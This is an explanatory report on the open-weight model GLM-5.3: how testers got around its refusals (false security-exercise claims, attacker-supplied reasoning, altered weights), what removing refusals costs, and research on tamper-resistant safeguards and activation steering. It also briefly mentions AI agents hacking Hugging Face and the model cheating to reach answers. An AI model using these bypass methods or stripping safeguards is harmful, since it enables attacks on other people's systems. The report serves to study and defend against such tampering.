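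A delay also does not make the refusals permanent. Any improvements Z.ai made during the two weeks went into the weights, so anyone who downloaded the weights could remove them.

### Anthropic's tests of the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses when asked outright to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways around this refusal, each 50 times in a simulated setting, and Fasano and colleagues report that the methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the success rate for each method.

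| Method | What the attacker must control | GLM-5.3 complied | Safeguarded Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that the task is a security exercise | The prompt | 64% | Refused |
| Attacker supplies the start of the model's reasoning | The software around the model, or an interface that allows this | 92% | Anthropic's API does not allow it |
| Altered weights | The weights | 100% | Weights not available |

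These figures are rough because each method had 50 runs. The 64% comes from 32 of 50 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 76%.

Anthropic says the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but only the false cover story was tried on both companies' models. Claude was protected from the other two methods because Anthropic runs the servers and decides what customers can access. This is a real obstacle for an attacker, but it isn't evidence of how firmly Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse. If someone stole Claude's weights, its refusals might be as easy to remove as GLM-5.3's. The tests also don't show that Claude's safeguards stop every attack, since the UK institute's experts found a partial jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours.

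An attacker may not need to bypass GLM-5.3's refusals. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the unaltered official release through 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, and the model refused none of the tasks. It completed three scenarios at least once, moving between machines in a simulated network until it obtained the target data. That was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, although *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

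Yet the same official release refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. Its refusals probably depend on whether a request looks harmful, and a technical task inside a test network often doesn't. Karne found that Gemma and its monitors similarly depended on explicit wording.

### How capable the model is

Anthropic also measured what GLM-5.3 can do when it does not refuse. On ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance alone could easily produce a larger difference, since two equally good models with success rates this low would typically differ by about ten. On a separate set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

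Two sessions with Anthropic researchers show how little human work such attacks now take. In one, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day while a researcher spent less than an hour supervising it. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

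The browser result matters because memorized code can inflate a model's score on tests that use public programs. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and examined successful runs by GLM-5.3. In roughly 80% of them, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the success. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. An undiscovered flaw leaves no clean original to compare with, so this kind of memory can't explain the ability Anthropic's researcher saw.

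Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative, and the study ends with a request that governments test the model's successors. Vonk also points out that the study describes the release as "without meaningful safeguards" and does not mention the two-week delay. He thinks both accounts could be true, because Z.ai may have spent those weeks on refusals that turned out to be removable.

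CAISI, which has no products to sell, had published an assessment on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but estimated that it was about four months behind the best US models. CAISI's ExploitBench figures look very different from Anthropic's.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.2% | Mythos Preview, 13.7% |
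| Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best US model, 100% |

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Anthropic counts complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI takes the best of three attempts at each task and gives partial credit. If every attempt had the same independent 12.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be

$$1-(1-0.122)^3 \approx 0.32$$

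Real attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the true effect of three tries is probably smaller. Partial credit would account for most of the remaining gap.

Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used a model it had announced in April, and CAISI used the best US model available by September. GLM-5.3 can therefore be both "nearly level with Mythos Preview" and "about four months behind." On ExploitGym, a second test that CAISI ran, the best US model scored 44.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 9.4%.

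Both testers switched off the US models' safeguards. CAISI says in its assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, that it does this to measure a model's maximum capability, and that the public versions have the safeguards on. The ranking may therefore be reversed for someone Anthropic has not vetted. Fable 5's classifiers flagged almost every attempt on ExploitBench, while anyone with the hardware can run GLM-5.3, which produced 50 exploits.

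### What it costs to remove the refusals

Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals to see what this would take. By Vonk's account of the study, it took about 2,200 GPU hours and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The low price fits the finding that refusals depend largely on a small part of a model's activations, called the refusal direction.

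A single attacker would probably spend more on running the model than on altering it. The full GLM-5.3 fills 141 files and needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker would have to rent or buy. GLM-5.3-Flash can run at home, and the programmer jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, estimates that the hardware for this costs $5,000 to $15,000.

Most users of altered models never pay for the alteration, because one person can do the work and publish the result. On 4 September, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, jyn described an altered version. The group behind it reported that the altered model refused none of the requests in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The version on Z.ai's servers still declined to explain how to build a pipe bomb. Making removal three times as expensive would protect little, since one willing modifier could still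 supply everyone else.

Anthropic's figures on removing refusal also have some support from an uploader who, unlike Anthropic, is promoting an altered GLM-5.3. The uploader advertises that the model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which falls within Anthropic's range, though uploaders may exaggerate how compliant their models are.

### Hosts and sellers of altered copies

Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, hosts many of these copies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the refusals. The figure predates GLM-5.3. It counts models by label, so it includes small and weak ones, and it doesn't measure how many people use them.

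Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether it covers an altered model depends on what "designed" means. A model without refusals will help with an attack, but it will also answer a novelist or a security tester, and no one can tell from the files what the modifier intended. In practice, the decision may depend on the advertised purpose. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 labelled in its title as being for offensive cyber operations. Another GLM-5.3 without refusals, from the same uploader but labelled differently, stayed available to users who accepted certain conditions.

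Even this rule did not explain every case. In November Stokel-Walker found other models on the site that their makers marketed for attacks. The makers of one, a GLM-5.3 derivative, said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model but left these up.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to a platform offering everybody a model with them already removed. A platform's decision whether to host such a model can matter even though it can't stop an expert, because most people who would misuse the model lack the skill or patience to make one.

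Other companies sell access to altered models that run on their own servers, so customers don't need the hardware either. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, describes a subscription that launched in September. The seller's front page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers GLM-5.3 without refusals and lists security testers, researchers and defence contractors among its intended customers. In place of the safeguard removed from the weights, the seller offers separate software that lets customers set and enforce their own rules for what the model may do. The seller keeps no customer data by default, which makes misuse harder to detect afterwards.

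### The case for publishing anyway

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on 6 October that there was little evidence of harm. More than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a lack of attributed misuse is weaker evidence for an open model than for a closed one. Anthropic and OpenAI can find misuse in their own records and report it. When a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no developer has a record of the conversation, and the victim usually sees only the attack.

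Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). In his view, the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He also cited reports that cyberattack responders were strained, and read this as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures do not show whether publishing GLM-5.3 was a mistake, because a defender may have found a disclosed vulnerability first, and AI can speed up discovery whether the model is open or closed.

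Defenders do gain from open models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Z.ai launched a service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3 that scans code for vulnerabilities, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes the model as a cheaper way for companies to check their own systems. An open model is especially useful for legitimate work that a closed model's classifiers block, such as authorised break-in tests. In July, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, the company's questions about the incident triggered the filters of closed models, so it used an open model to investigate.

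That example comes from Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review and also covers the political argument for openness. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason to publish models is to prevent a few companies from concentrating power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models. He also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on and has moved to buy Hugging Face.

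Some toolmakers object to trained-in refusals in principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes them, calls them "censorship" and says that removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, a company should not decide what adults may ask a program on their own computers. The argument is strong when the answer mainly concerns the person asking, but much weaker when the answer is a working attack on someone else's system. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction helped make removal easy, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

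A Lawfare commentary published in July, before GLM-5.3 was public, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urged governments to prepare for a world where everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 at their desk, and to put more effort into securing their systems than into guardrails and export bans. The shrinking gap between open and closed models supports that forecast. But even a few months' delay lets defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find first, so restricting access and improving defences can work together.

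### Why nobody can recall the weights

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 centrally in June, but a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has no connection to Z.ai's servers, so Z.ai can't see who is using it, change its weights or switch it off. Z.ai can publish a new version with stronger refusals, but the old files will keep working, and the MIT licence allows people to keep, alter and share them. If Hugging Face deletes a model, anyone who has a copy can upload it somewhere else.

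Safer versions of GLM-5.3 reach the users who were least likely to cause harm. A company that builds a customer-service product on the model may gladly install an update, but someone planning an attack has good reason to keep the old version. This limits the comparison that supporters of open models often make with open-source software such as Linux, where a large community finds and fixes flaws. The comparison holds for flaws that hurt the person running the software, because that person wants the fix, but a refusal mostly protects other people from the user.

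A developer's last chance to limit misuse comes before it publishes the weights. According to Newsroom America, many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and is opened up as its safety becomes clearer. Z.ai's two weeks were a short version of this. A developer can reverse any stage before the weights are released, so the tests that matter most come before then, and they need to cover what the model does after someone has removed its refusals. Researchers are also trying to train safeguards that are harder to remove.

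A published model can still become less dangerous, though its developer has little to do with it. As software makers fix the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find, the same copy becomes less useful to an attacker. It remains just as dangerous to organisations that do not install the patches.

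## Training meant to survive tampering

Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200. Researchers have tried two defences against such tampering. Some simulate attacks during training and adjust the model's weights until those attacks stop working. Others leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has little to reveal even if it never refuses. Outside testers have broken most defences of the first kind. Models trained on filtered data have held up better, but so far mainly in tests by the people who built them.

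Both methods address the same weakness. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to continue text from a large collection of documents. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. An attacker who fine-tunes the model therefore only has to undo the refusal training, not teach the model virology. This often takes only a few dozen steps, each of which updates the weights once after a batch of examples.

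### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They started with a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, so the model can no longer answer questions about the subject. Used alone, this kind of safeguard is easy to remove.

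The rehearsal then ran for 750 rounds. In each round, the software simulated several attacks by fine-tuning the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measured how far the attacked versions had recovered the hazardous knowledge. It then adjusted the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

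The first term, which ordinary refusal training lacks, is an average over simulated attacks. It is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge. The second term is low when the unattacked model handles ordinary text as well as before. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. If the training works, an attacker who fine-tunes the resulting weights can no longer quickly restore the hazardous knowledge.

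How well this training worked depended on its exact goal. When the team trained for the attacker's error to be large, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. The table shows average scores after 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. LLMU did best among the earlier methods.

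| Subject | No safeguard | LLMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the attacked models' scores much closer to random guessing than earlier methods did, but it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, a model with TAR fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

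These figures are averages over many attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against a form of fine-tuning that changes few weights and takes less compute, and against some settings left out of the rehearsal.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, moves the safeguard to pretraining. The team removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Over 90% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further review. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest. A milder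 version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

An attacker can restore knowledge that a model was trained to withhold, but has to teach a filtered model the subject from the beginning. To test this, the team fine-tuned its models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give them the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers used for comparison.

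Filtering information out of a model's training data does not help if the user supplies that information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model each question with its abstract. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breakers stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters less when a web search can find the information, because the attacker could then read it without the model.

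Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, their models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch. A model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Filtering therefore can't replace training a model to refuse, because it makes harmful answers less useful but doesn't make the model less likely to give them.

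It is also unclear whether data filtering would work for hacking. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A model that had never learned how attackers exploit software would probably be poor at finding flaws, an ability that was a selling point of GLM-5.3. They also mention that an attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective, so the details of the filter may matter a great deal.

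The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* were also limited in scope. The models were small, had no training as chat assistants and were less capable than other open models of their size. The team measured their knowledge with test questions rather than tasks resembling weapons work. In an extension, the team trained the models on deliberately false biology to suppress the real knowledge further, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

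### The first independent check

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested TAR and a related defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, and its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi's team stayed close to the attacks that each defence's developers said it could withstand, but changed small details of the test.

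RepNoise's original test code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. As their first change, Qi's team shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates tested, which set how far each training step moves the weights, the most harmful of the five runs made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. Repeating the attacks also exposed weaknesses in TAR. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi's team ran each attack five times, the highest score was always above 60%, close to the original model's score.

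An attack with a 30% chance of success on a single run has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. A developer who runs the attack once will most likely see it fail and report that the defence held.

Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks were more reliable with standard training software than with the developers' own code. A minor adjustment to the training schedule made them more effective still, because much of TAR's protection came from instability in the first steps of an attack, and a steadier start avoided it. Changing the question format also showed that the model still had the knowledge. The first published version of TAR scored 25% on the biology questions in the usual format, but over 45% when the testers used the model's normal chat format and had someone read the full answers.

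TAR's developers released a second version without this flaw, but it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Qi's team also tested it on tasks that the original evaluation had left out.

| Test | Original model | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
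| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The last row shows that the training meant to protect one kind of knowledge weakened the model's ordinary refusals. Someone who looked only at the WMDP score would have thought the model was safer.

Qi and colleagues compared such defences to household safes, which testers may certify to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That rating is useful because it states the tools and the time, and they did not conclude that the defences are worthless. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The final version, which acknowledges discussions with several of them, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

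### Thousands of steps claimed, hundreds confirmed

By early 2026, developers had tested dozens of defences in so many different ways that nobody could compare them. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put them through the same attacks. For most of its 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, software searched 40 settings for the most harmful result. Models had to keep 90% of their general score, because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without this rule, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its score on general knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with every request without giving any useful help.

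Jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak, was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. However, its average harmfulness was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning.

The second finding is that ordinary post-training, which turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant, seemed to make Qwen3 models a little harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models a little easier. After tampering, the Llama assistants gave better answers to harmful requests than the raw models did but refused no less often, so part of what looks like low tamper resistance is competence.

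The third finding is that current defences mostly fail. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than the other published defences did. But before any attack, TAR had already cut the model's general score from about 45% to 18%. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The team also applied seven defences itself, to three models. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models.

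The defences did better against weak attacks. When the team limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though a full-strength attack still defeated it. Such a defence could be useful where a business may weaken its model by accident, or where a developer runs the fine-tuning service and can limit what customers do.

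In a March 2026 review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples or steps, but independent testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a developer usually chooses a list of attacks in advance and reports the average result, while an outside tester keeps changing the settings until an attack works.

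Steps are also a poor measure of an attack's length, because the number of examples per step varies. Some of TAR's original tests ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples. The attacks on the filtered models ran for 10,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 160,000 examples. They were ten times as long in steps but only two and a half times as long in examples.

The 10,000-step figure for filtering also comes from its developers. TamperBench did not test filtered models, and Stephen Casper co-wrote that benchmark, the review and *Deep Ignorance*. There is better reason to expect filtering to last than the defences that failed, but outsiders have not yet subjected it to the kind of hostile testing that revealed those defences' weaknesses.

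Developers of open-weight models rarely test them with adversarial fine-tuning before release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of such a test.

### Scoring the whole attack

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, and so miss how long its safeguard held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The score at step $t$ is their product, and the total adds it up over an attack of $T$ steps:

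$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot \text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

Dividing the tamper resistance integral (TRI) by $T$ gives an average between 0 and 1, the scale of the published results. Because TRI multiplies safety by ability, extra safety cannot make up for lost ability.

In an invented example, models A and B both start with a safety of 0.70 and a capability of 0.60, for a score of 0.42. Both end with a safety of 0.30 and the same capability, for a score of 0.18. Model A's safety lasts for 400 steps, while model B's drops within 100. A third model, C, is so damaged that it hardly answers anything, and it has a safety of 0.90 and a capability of 0.15 throughout.

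| Model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

A before-and-after test would rate A and B the same. A test of safety alone would put C first. (The averages assume that scores change evenly between measurements.)

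TAR resembled model C. It came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing on four-option questions would have given 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Guessing would also have earned a higher overall score than TAR's, about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19.

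The ranking is less informative near the top. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, ranked first at 0.358. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama scored 0.316. Changing the batch size of the attack, which ought not to matter, moved the Llama's score by 0.022, so the 0.005 gap between the two is too small to show a benefit from the defence. The score also counts any wrong answer as safe, whether the model has lost the knowledge or never had it.

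### Tampering without any training

TAR and similar methods are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests two known techniques that require control of the model but no further training. One suppresses the refusal direction, and the other interferes with the start of the model's answer.

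They tested TAR and a defence called SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire by tying it to a loss of general ability. Without an attack, models with these defences generally fulfilled fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Under attack, the figure rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the team suppressed the refusal direction:

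| Set of requests | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, attacked | TAR, no attack | TAR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

TAR is an exception to the headline "below 10%" on HarmBench, where it fulfilled 29% of requests before any attack. TAR's lower figures under attack may partly reflect damage to the model, whose general-knowledge score had dropped from 68.0% to 47.4%. The figures under attack also favor the attacker, because a request counts as fulfilled if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

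The defences failed because they rest on the wrong assumption that an attacker has to train harmful behaviour into the model. The model already has the knowledge from pretraining, and only its refusal prevents the harmful behaviour. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same weakness in three other models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one that its developers had made safer during pretraining. It recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

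Kuo and colleagues propose a repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). "Abliteration" is the common name for removing the refusal direction. ART uses the same idea as TAR with a different rehearsal. In each round, the software suppresses the refusal direction, checks how readily the altered model produces harmful text, and adjusts the original weights to make such text less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests fulfilled after each type of attack was:

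| Defence | After fine-tuning | After suppressing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Each method helps most against the attack simulated in its training, and combining them helps against both attacks. But even in the best result in the table, the attack still succeeds on more than 40% of harmful requests. ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In one test, a small Gemma model refused none of the harmless instructions before ART and 11% of them after.

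The figures also show how much a defence's score depends on the setup. TAR let through 83% of requests here and 26% in the same paper's first experiment, even though both used the same base model, requests and type of attack.

### Whether a higher price is enough

Nobody expects a trained-in safeguard to hold forever against someone who has the model's weights. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it sufficiently burdensome. The case for trying is that many people who might misuse a model have little money, skill or patience, and even a modest obstacle will stop some of them. This argument is easier to judge by looking separately at the computing, skill and data that tampering requires.

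The computing for these attacks is cheap. Each 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 GPU hours, which comes to about $70 at the $2 an hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The filtered models have been shown to resist this much tampering, so fully breaking one could cost more. Larger models would also cost more to attack. But someone with the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for very little money.

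One person can also pay for everyone, as with GLM-5.3. If a better defence raised the price of removal from $70 to $7,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the result, that would be $7 each. A higher price therefore works best against attackers who cannot share the cost, for instance because they need an unusual model or want to stay unnoticed.

Skill used to be a larger obstacle to tampering than computing power. Qi's team needed experience to see why TAR's defence held in some runs and how to get around it. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken this barrier, and the models that most need protection are also the most able to help remove it from other models. GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and fine-tuning a model is better documented than finding such flaws. Some of the work hardly needs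 an agent, since TamperBench already automates the search for effective settings.

If costs keep falling, a safeguard buys time. Suppose that removing it costs $C$ today, that an attacker can spend $B$, and that the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year. The attacker can afford it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r} \text{ years}$$

If removing the safeguards costs $10,000, an attacker has $1,000, and the cost halves every year, $t$ is 3.3 years. If agents and cheaper chips together cut the cost to a quarter each year, $t$ is 1.7 years. Making removal ten times as expensive would double $t$ in either case. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards. This limits how much protection a higher removal cost can add, and the limit falls as pretraining a model of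 given ability gets cheaper.

The few years in the example could be valuable if defenders use them to patch software or improve controls on dangerous materials. They offer little reassurance when a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because the safeguard then has to stop the best-equipped attacker as well as the typical one.

The need for training data is the obstacle to tampering most likely to last, and it applies mainly to filtered models. An attacker can remove refusals with some examples of compliance, which are easy to find or write, but restoring missing expertise requires accurate text on the subject. *Deep Ignorance* notes that WMDP's questions and documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to produce. It suggests that gathering the truly dangerous kind could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. It is unknown how much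 such text an attack would need.

An AI agent could write the text that was filtered out, but only if it had the knowledge itself and would share it. An attacker with access to such an agent would have no reason to put that knowledge back into a filtered model. Filtering one model's training data therefore gives little protection once another developer publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

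## Activation steering used as a safeguard

Activation steering alters a model's activations each time the model runs, without changing its weights. Refusal training and data filtering, by contrast, shape the weights before release. An operator can add steering to a finished model without retraining it and adjust its strength at any time. Several 2026 studies found that steering can also weaken refusals by accident, even when it is used for a purpose unrelated to safety. Google and Anthropic have published accounts of running probes, which read activations without changing them, on real traffic.

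### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. The match does not have to be exact for steering to work, as Ostermann and colleagues note. To steer a model towards refusal, an operator runs it on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the activations in one layer. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$. In later runs, the software adds a multiple of $v$ to that layer's activations $h$:

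$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the other way.

Suppose each activation contains two numbers, although real ones contain thousands. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 1). The direction $v$ is the difference between these averages, (4, 2). The later layers produce a refusal whenever the two numbers add up to more than 6. A disguised harmful request with activations (3, 2) adds up to 5, so the model answers it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the software adds (2, 1) to get (5, 3), which adds up to 8, so the model refuses.

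Steering at this strength adds 3 to the total of every request, including harmless ones. The model still answers the prompt at (1, 1), but the total for the one at (3, 1) rises from 4 to 7, so the model now refuses it. A strength of 0.3 would be enough to stop the disguised request while still letting the model answer both harmless ones. In real traffic, harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no single strength works correctly for every request.

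### Steering only when something looks wrong

Conditional steering checks whether a request or answer looks harmful and changes the model's activations only when it does. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, describe BarrierSteer, which repeats this check for every token the model writes. They collected a model's activations during safe and unsafe answers and trained a small neural network to turn them into a score $b(h)$, which is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones.

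When the score falls below zero, BarrierSteer calculates a correction. The model's activations have just moved from $h_{t-1}$ to $h_t$. The software replaces this step with the closest alternative step $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u + \gamma\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

Here $\nabla b$ is the direction in which the score $b$ rises fastest, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. When $b$ is negative, the condition requires a step that raises the score, and the required rise grows with $\gamma$ and with how far $b$ is below zero. The direction of the step depends on the current activations, whereas simple steering always adds the same $v$.

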